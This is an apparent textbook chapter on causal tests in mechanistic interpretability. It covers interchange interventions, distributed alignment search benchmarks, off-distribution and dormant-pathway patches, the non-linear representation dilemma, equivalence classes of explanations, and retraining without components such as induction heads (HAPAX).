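The two perfect scores meant different things. In the language task, Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace into one part for each word. Swapping both words' identities also swaps the relation between them, so the test can succeed even if the network never stores the relation itself. In the first task, they could not split the comparisons into the individual items. A perfect score therefore shows that the algorithm predicts the effects of the swap, but a different algorithm might predict them equally well and describe the component better.

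### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues included such tests in *MIB*, the benchmark they also used to compare circuits. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
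|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 78% (93%) | 69% (77%) | 52% (66%) |
| Selected neurons | 57% (66%) | 64% (69%) | 52% (64%) |
| Selected principal components | 65% (76%) | 65% (78%) | 47% (61%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 56% (66%) | 64% (73%) | 41% (60%) |
| Whole activation | 49% (69%) | 52% (61%) | 35% (46%) |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes each activation using a few features from a very large set. Distributed alignment search had the best average results. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because it is the only method compared here that learns its features from the algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons.

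Patching a late activation can transfer the finished answer from one prompt to another without isolating the step that produced it. For example, patching the whole activation in the best layer scored 100% on the final answer to the multiple-choice question, but only 69% on the position of that answer.

The results for the carry were weak. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, distributed alignment search scored 31%, compared with 30% for patching the whole activation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable or represent it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. The hypothesis that a component holds the carry makes a clear prediction, but no method has shown convincingly that these models contain such a component.

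Later entries to the benchmark improved some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's two variants of distributed alignment search, both of which add nonlinear steps. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1, the simpler variant averaged 84%, compared with 75% for the standard method in the same comparison. For the carry, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for the standard method. The more complex variant did about as well as the simpler one on most variables.

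Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation might itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. This problem is similar to one with probes, and it becomes severe when the transformation is unrestricted.

### When the state does not transfer

A component can pass several weaker tests and still fail to carry its supposed content into a new prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about attention heads:

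- Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- Same-prompt repair: after an ablation, restoring the head's own activation undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's activation into another prompt makes the model perform the source prompt's computation.

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

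To test necessity, Quirke set each head's output to zero and looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one type of prompt more than on the others. This produced a set of five heads with clearly selective effects in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type. A classifier using the selected heads' activations could distinguish the prompt types with 76% to 93% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the prompt types at least as well, so this information was not specific to the selected heads.

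The repair test also always succeeds if a head's own activation is restored at every position, because this completely undoes the ablation, whatever the activation contains. Quirke therefore restored it only at the prompt positions or only at the answer positions, which shows when the model needs the head.

The most detailed case is Qwen's clock arithmetic, which includes questions about the time some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability by about 85%. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was 0.486. For the main head, restoring the activation at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%. The head therefore seems to act while the model processes the question, as a head that selects between adding and subtracting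 would.

Quirke then moved this head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than tripled its probability. The rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where the source and target prompts required the same computation, so the first result does not show that the head carries the instruction to add. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad information about the source prompt and not the operation.

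This head is in the model's first layer, where a head's only input is the words of the prompt and their positions, so it isn't surprising that its state carries general information about the wording. Quirke moved the head's whole output. Moving smaller parts of it might still reveal one that carries the operation.

The other cases failed in different ways. In total, eight of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke presents as representative did most of their work at prompt positions, and none passed the transfer test. These are five of them:

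| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Result of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | Source answer rose by 1.209, but by 1.338 in the control |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 1.00 | Almost no effect (+0.001) |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | Source answer became less likely (−0.21) |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | Almost no effect (+0.001) |
| Mistral, comparison | 0.95 | Matched controls moved by a similar amount |

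### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A failed transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a state that does transfer. Quirke ran two positive controls to check this. The first used a function vector, an activation pattern that stands for a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the vector never overrode the instruction.

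The second control used a small transformer trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. Quirke trained it from three random starting points. All three networks learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a compact state for the operation. In that network, the intervention made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control of the same size. The other two networks can't be used to judge whether the test works, because they lack a compact state for the operation.

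Neither control matches the main experiment, which tried to override an explicit instruction by moving the state of an attention head in a large model. So Quirke doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable state for the operation.

The target prompt may also have prevented a real effect from showing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied what happens when a researcher adds a direction associated with a concept to a model's activation. They estimate the effect as a product of three factors:

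- capacity, which is how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction;
- responsiveness, which is how far the context allows the concept to become more likely;
- alignment, which is how well the change favours words for the concept over other words.

Shafran and Geva found that, across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while poor alignment could reverse it. A prompt that explicitly asks for subtraction may make an answer based on addition unlikely, so a state could encode the operation and still fail to change the output. This is only a possible explanation for Quirke's results, because Shafran and Geva added directions instead of moving the states of heads.

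Quirke also tested two-step arithmetic problems, such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c. A classifier could easily read the first operation from Qwen's residual stream. But adding the direction that separates the two operations produced the source operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. In one of these two cases, the intervention barely affected the model, so the failure there is weaker evidence. A second form of problem gave the same result, but an attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed before producing any evidence.

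The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Quirke used 25 questions of each type with fixed wording, and the main transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The study is good evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that. It gives little idea of how often attention heads in general would fail the fourth test.

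### What a successful transfer adds

A passed transfer test supports the claim that later parts of the network treat the component's state as a particular value, even in a prompt where that value is wrong. A passed ablation doesn't support this kind of claim about content. If a patch makes a model answer 45 to 12 + 23, and matched controls don't, the model has made the mistake that a false carry would cause. General damage would be very unlikely to produce that answer repeatedly.

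The changed answer also bears on Harding's criteria for representation. It shows that the network can use the information in the component, and the error is the one we would expect if the component misrepresented the sum as having a carry. Yetman's condition of robust behaviour would also require the transfer to work across tasks and on prompts unlike those the researcher used to find the component.

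Patching doesn't replace ablation, however, because patching a component may change the answer even if the model normally relies on a different component. A patch can also activate a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Ablating the component and any backups on ordinary prompts helps test whether the model needs the component for those prompts.

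## When a successful patch does not reveal the mechanism the network uses

A patch can make a network give the answer a hypothesis predicts and still mislead the researcher about how the network normally works. The patch may put the network into a state it never reaches without the patch, or activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. Even if neither happens, several incompatible explanations may predict the same answer.

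### States the network never reaches

Patching combines parts of two internal states, and the result may be off-distribution, meaning a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the state from the second input gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

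Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching individual neurons can push activations outside the region they normally occupy, for almost any shape of region. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), the only exception is a box whose sides line up with the neurons, because each neuron's range in such a box does not depend on the other neurons' values.

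They also measured the effect in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for three methods of altering activations. One adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is distributed alignment search. They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

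A patch that pushes activations outside their natural range is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W, then adding any vector *v* in the null space of W (so that W*v* = 0) changes nothing downstream. A patch can also be harmless if it changes a value's size but not its sign, and later layers use only the sign. Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out within a layer doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could invalidate a claim about the individual weights inside.

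### The right answer through a silent unit

A small network from the same paper shows how an unnatural state can do harm. It has three units that output zero unless their input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if the sum of their outputs is above zero. Each class has two inputs. The patch adds the average class A state minus the average class B state, which should make the network classify a class B input as class A.

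| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both class B inputs, but on the first it succeeds only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who checked only the outputs could wrongly conclude that the patch worked both times through the mechanism the network normally uses to output class A.

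Such a patch may also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. With the patch applied on the first input, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural inputs, the network never answers C when the signal is below 1. Tests that used only signals below 0.75 would miss the problem.

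They propose training the alignment search to produce more natural states. For each patch, they find natural inputs for which the algorithm's variables have the values the patch is meant to produce. They average the activations on those inputs and add a penalty for the patched state's distance from that average. In a language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also helped the learned alignment work on classes left out of training.

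However, an average of natural states is not always natural. In the three-unit network, averaging the two class A states gives a sum of 0, so the network would not assign the average to class A. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They had no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

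### Detecting the harmful cases

Testing a detector requires knowing which successful patches worked for the wrong reason, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted pathway starts with units that respond only when the activation along some direction in a layer exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value on any benchmark prompt, so the pathway is inactive on all those prompts and the model answers them as before. A patch that pushes the activation past the threshold switches the pathway on, which can change the answer. To test whether a successful patch depended on the pathway, they repeated the patch with the pathway disabled. If the answer flipped back, they labelled the patch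 a wrong-mechanism success.

The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". Each detector's score, its AUROC, is how often it rated an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success, with 0.5 being chance.

An obvious way to detect misleading patches is to measure the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural one. This measure never scored above 0.62, and on the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change to the state, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

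Their own detector looks at what happens after the patch. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then reruns the patched model with every such neuron held within its range. The score is the part of the decision that disappears, relative to the model's typical margin between the two answers:

score = max(0, margin before − margin after) / typical margin

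This detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The high scores are partly a result of the test's design, because holding neurons within their ranges nearly switches off those pathways. A harder test used pathways that spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so only the combination of activations was unnatural. For these pathways, Liu and Chen also tried moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before applying the limits.

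| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural state | Limiting each neuron | Moving towards natural states first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Verb agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Verb agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
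| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verb agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helped in most cases, but no detector worked reliably for Qwen on the pronoun task. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss a pathway through attention or other positions. Self-repair can distort its score, because limiting some neurons may make later ones respond. A low score doesn't show that the patch used the normal mechanism, though a high score is a good reason to distrust the patch.

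### Dormant pathways

Even a patch along a single direction can combine unused information with an unused pathway. Suppose unit 1 is 0 for singular nouns and 1 for plural nouns, but its output weight is 0. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 but is always 0. Neither unit passes information about grammatical number to the rest of the network.

Now patch along the diagonal between the two units, the direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). The patched state is

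h′ = h(t) + (v · h(s) − v · h(t)) v

where *t* is the target and *s* is the source. Patching from a plural source, with state (1, 0), into a singular target, with state (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). Unit 2 moves from 0 to 0.5 and the output rises by 1. In the opposite direction, the patched state is (0.5, −0.5) and the output falls by 1. The difference between the two inputs comes entirely from unit 1, and the effect on the output comes entirely from unit 2.

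Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call unit 1's direction causally disconnected and unit 2's dormant. Their version of the example adds a third unit that does the real work. On input *x*, the three units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, and the output is always *x*. Patching unit 3 from input *x*′ into input *x* changes the output to *x*′, as it should. But patching along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 gives

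2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The two patches give identical outputs for every pair of inputs, so no measure of interchange accuracy can distinguish them. Erasing the diagonal direction would also mislead, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which changes the output. Patching units 1 and 2 in full reveals the problem, because it inserts (1, 0), which leaves unit 2 at 0 and the output unchanged.

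In transformers, many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and then combines them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the names task, where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether that name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this information in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries it to later heads, and another in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

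| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |

A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it favours the wrong name. Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference for the correct name, while patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. As in the small example, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect.

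Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found more examples in factual recall and showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. This could explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact the model recalls by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

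### Is it an illusion, and how common is it?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that carries real information will often have a disconnected part.

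They demonstrate this with the same three-unit network. Unit 3 is the faithful direction, but part of it lies in the null space of the output weights. If *x* is 1 and *x*′ is 5, patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5. They calculate that patching without the null-space part raises the output only to 1.8. The faithful direction would therefore look like an illusion under the test Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

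The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching requires a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output all the way to 5. But the rescaled direction is the same whether the researcher starts from unit 3 or from the misleading diagonal, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two here, and Wu and colleagues' main point still holds.

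They also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a null result. A patch can greatly reduce a model's preference without changing its answer. For example, if a model assigns one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model still outputs the same name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task and that three patches of this size together would switch the answer.

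Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the other fact's answer. Researchers should fit a direction on many examples and test it on different ones.

The two groups' results agree on the MLP. Wu and colleagues found 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries almost no information about name position. They are right that the MLP direction is a fact about the network's geometry, but patching the whole layer shows that GPT-2 doesn't use this direction to track name position.

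Liu and Chen's planted pathways are evidence of how readily a search finds hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on planted pathways that push neurons outside their ranges, when these were present. On verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. The search is optimised only to produce the right answer, so it uses whichever pathway makes that easier.

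In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers mostly prevented patches from succeeding through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search was also barred from the directions that carry the real signal, the remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways, despite the penalty.

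In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes did, even when the search excluded the genuine direction and the main axis of variation. The exception was Qwen, where 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement depended heavily on such neurons under the same restriction, though nobody knows whether these used the wrong mechanism.

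When a patch succeeds through the wrong mechanism, the same check would catch 80% to 94% of the cases that push neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that don't. So hidden pathways that push neurons outside their ranges seem rare in ordinary patching experiments, at least on these tasks. We don't know how common the other kind is.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. More flexible maps could find such a variable, but they need some limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, which makes the test meaningless.

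The proof constructs a suitable map one layer at a time:

1. Different inputs always produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input.
2. The map can therefore work out what value the algorithm's variable has on that input and write it into one coordinate. It keeps the rest of the information in spare coordinates.
3. A patch replaces the value in that coordinate with the value from another input. The map then has to convert the new combination back into an activation.
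4. It can choose any activation from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Such an activation exists because the proof assumes that every layer can lead to every possible output.

When a patch moves a carry from 17 + 25 into 12 + 23, the map only needs to convert "a carry of 1, and everything else from 12 + 23" into some activation that makes the network answer 45. The network may never have computed a carry itself, in which case the map computed it and supplied an activation that produces the right output.

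The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task. Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on networks that can't.

One study used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the names task. The algorithm's variable was whether the repeated name came first or second, and the flexible map was a reversible neural network with up to eight layers. The match reached 100% interchange accuracy even in untrained models with random weights. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of items, the most complex maps scored over 80% on an untrained network.

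An untrained model has no mechanism for completing sentences with the right name. But it preserves information about its input, and the map learned to turn that information into the right answers. This is the most extreme form of the danger that Arad and colleagues warned of.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

False matches can arise even without very flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to count the explanations that pass standard tests. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

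An algorithm can compute the XOR of two bits in several ways. It can check that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1. Or it can check whether only the first bit is 1, check whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true. A mechanistic explanation should specify which steps the network follows and which neurons perform them.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by keeping part of the network and removing the rest. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "both bits are 1", consistent with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

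In another experiment, researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons in a network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms matched the network with 100% interchange accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect matches. The interchange tests therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks.

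The circuit counts probably overstate the number of distinct explanations. A perfect circuit may remain perfect with an unnecessary neuron added, and the count then includes both versions. The tasks are also tiny, and a richer task could rule out many alternatives. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. That network still has only two possible answers, so the result is weak evidence about language models, whose behaviour researchers can test in far more ways.

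### Ways to narrow the choice

One response to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as it should if the model was learning the mechanism. But some features may not be linear, and a linear map could miss them. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. There is no agreed way to decide how much extra flexibility to allow a map.

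Patches that use linear maps can still succeed by activating dormant pathways. The misleading diagonal is a linear direction, and distributed alignment search found Liu and Chen's planted pathways using a single direction. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control, but it tests only whether the map can produce the result without anything the network learned.

Testing on new inputs also guards well against maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names that were not in its training data, it scored poorly. Testing it on new sentences with the same names had not exposed the memorisation. The test set should therefore differ from the training set in whatever the map could have memorised. But new inputs can't reveal a dormant pathway that works for every input, as the diagonal does in the three-unit network. Detecting such a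 pathway requires a different intervention, such as patching the whole component or checking later activations.

Researchers can also treat all the successful explanations as one equivalence class and report what they have in common. If all 85 circuits contained a certain neuron, researchers could say that the neuron was needed in any circuit that passed the test, without choosing between the circuits. Some differences within such a class may depend only on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer of their three-unit network turns the misleading diagonal into the faithful direction. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

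This approach doesn't go beyond what the tests have established, but nobody can list all the circuits in a large model. The equivalence class also depends on which tests have been run, and a new intervention may distinguish explanations that previously looked equally good. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. It didn't in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

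### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers think interpretability does not need to identify a unique mechanism. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model, even if another explanation works equally well. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute over dormant pathways partly in these terms. Makelov and colleagues want to know which mechanism the model uses, but a direction found by alignment search can still be a good way to change the model's behaviour.

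In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should measure progress on concrete tasks.

The pragmatic view suits a tool that monitors a model for harmful behaviour. The tool's users can count the problems it catches and the false alarms it raises, and they don't need to know whether its description of the model is the only correct one.

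Joshi and colleagues object, in their case for causal language, that a result may not carry over to new conditions. A tool's score measures only how useful it was on the cases people tried. In Grant and colleagues' example, the same patch gives the expected answer when a context signal is weak and a different one when it is strong. Knowing that the patch works through a normally silent unit would have been a reason to test it in more contexts.

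We also can't tell whether a component represents a concept from how useful it is for controlling the output. Patching along the diagonal in the three-unit network controls the output perfectly, but the network's own answers never depend on the diagonal. Anyone who only wants to change those answers can use the patch safely as long as the network stays the same. If further training changed the weight on unit 2, the network would still give the same answers, because unit 2 is always 0 without the patch, but the patch would stop working as expected.

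## Retraining without the component

Ablation and patching test a network that is already trained, so they can show that it uses a component, but not that it needed the component to learn the behaviour. Two of Saanum and colleagues' models fell to chance on a pattern task when their induction heads (the heads that continue repeated patterns) were ablated, but a network trained without such heads might have learned the task another way.

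### Use and acquisition

Suppose a network's output is w₁a + w₂b, where *a* and *b* are units that both copy the input *x*, and the right answer is *x*. Training happens to end with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Setting *a* to zero then makes every output zero, so the trained network uses *a*. But if *a* is held at zero throughout training, w₂ rises to 1 and the network is just as accurate. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present.

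Conversely, a component may help a network learn and then become unnecessary. Position embeddings, which encode where each token is in a transformer's input, are a partial example. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that they are important for effective training, but that researchers can remove them from a trained model and recover its abilities with a short period of further training. The need for further training suggests that the trained model was still using them to some extent.

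In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) raise a third possibility, that a structure is vestigial, like the human tailbone, but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. Ablation would then exaggerate the structure's importance.

| | Networks trained without the component learn the behaviour | Networks trained without it fail to learn |
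|---|---|---|
| Ablation after training breaks the behaviour | This network uses the component, but others can do without it | This network uses it, and learning may require it |
| Ablation after training does nothing | The component may be unnecessary throughout | The component may matter only during learning |

### Ways to train without a component

Researchers have four main options:

- delete the part from the architecture;
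- hold its activation fixed throughout training;
- change the training signal, so that nothing rewards the network for developing the component or a penalty discourages it;
- remove the relevant information from the data.

A network trained without a component can sometimes learn to perform that component's function another way. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) describes models of up to 1.3 billion parameters built without any position signal. Their internal states still encoded each token's approximate position, and their predictions were only slightly worse. This is probably because each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so the model can infer a token's position from how many tokens precede it. Models that read text in both directions did not learn position in this way.

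A penalty can target a property that no single part holds. Leavitt and Morcos used one to test whether image networks need class-selective units. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest is its average response to the others. They then added the network's average selectivity to the training loss. In one network this raised accuracy by over 2%. In another, selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. The networks had not simply spread the same selectivity over combinations of units, because the most selective combinations became less selective too. Hayne and colleagues had found that ablating selective, active units could do serious damage. Both results can be right, since a network may come to depend on selective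 units that it never had to develop.

Penalties can also fail to prevent the behaviour they target. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first tried to prevent induction heads by penalising their typical attention pattern. The pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. Resetting any head that began to show the pattern led to about three times as many induction heads as in normal training. In both cases copying still reduced the loss, so the model still learned to copy.

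### HAPAX: removing the reward for copying

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that this ability improves during the same short period of training when induction heads appear and the loss drops sharply. They hypothesised that induction heads drive a wide range of in-context learning.

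Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss skips every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. If "Mary Smith" has already appeared and "Mary" comes up again, the model's prediction of "Smith" no longer affects training. The loss is

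L = −(1/|U|) Σ_{t∈U} log p(x_t | x_{<t})

where U is the set of positions that remain. They trained a plain model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, the loss skipped 31.7% of them.

To measure copying, the researchers gave the models a random sequence of tokens, repeated it without its last token, and checked whether the models could supply the missing token. They also trained a control model whose loss skipped as many tokens as the HAPAX model's, but at random positions. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the plain model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The drop therefore came from which tokens the loss skipped, not how many. The control run stopped then, about a quarter of the way through training. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the plain model's, a smaller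 gap than at step 5,000.

They then tested in-context learning on 34 tasks whose answers the model must produce itself, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. In some tasks only a few answers are possible, so the correct one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by repeating it. A second version of the test therefore used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

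| Tasks | Plain | HAPAX | Plain, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
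| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models had similar average scores on the standard test, and the HAPAX model did better when the examples did not contain the answer. It also began to improve at about the same point in training as the plain model, but without the sudden change that normally accompanies induction heads.

The second version of the test, however, favours the HAPAX model. Its score rises when the answer is missing from the examples, which should make a task harder if anything. In judging sentiment, it rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, while the plain model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The masking rule probably explains this. The HAPAX loss counts only tokens that do not complete a repeated pair, so the best strategy in training is never to predict a repeat. HAPAX therefore stops rewarding copying and also teaches the model to avoid it, which lowers the score when the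 answer is among the examples and raises it when the answer is missing.

The comparison is fairest on tasks where the answer rarely appears in the examples, such as translation and tasks on word forms and meanings. On these, the two versions of the test give almost the same scores, and the HAPAX model does better on both versions. This is good evidence that a model can learn such tasks with much less copying.

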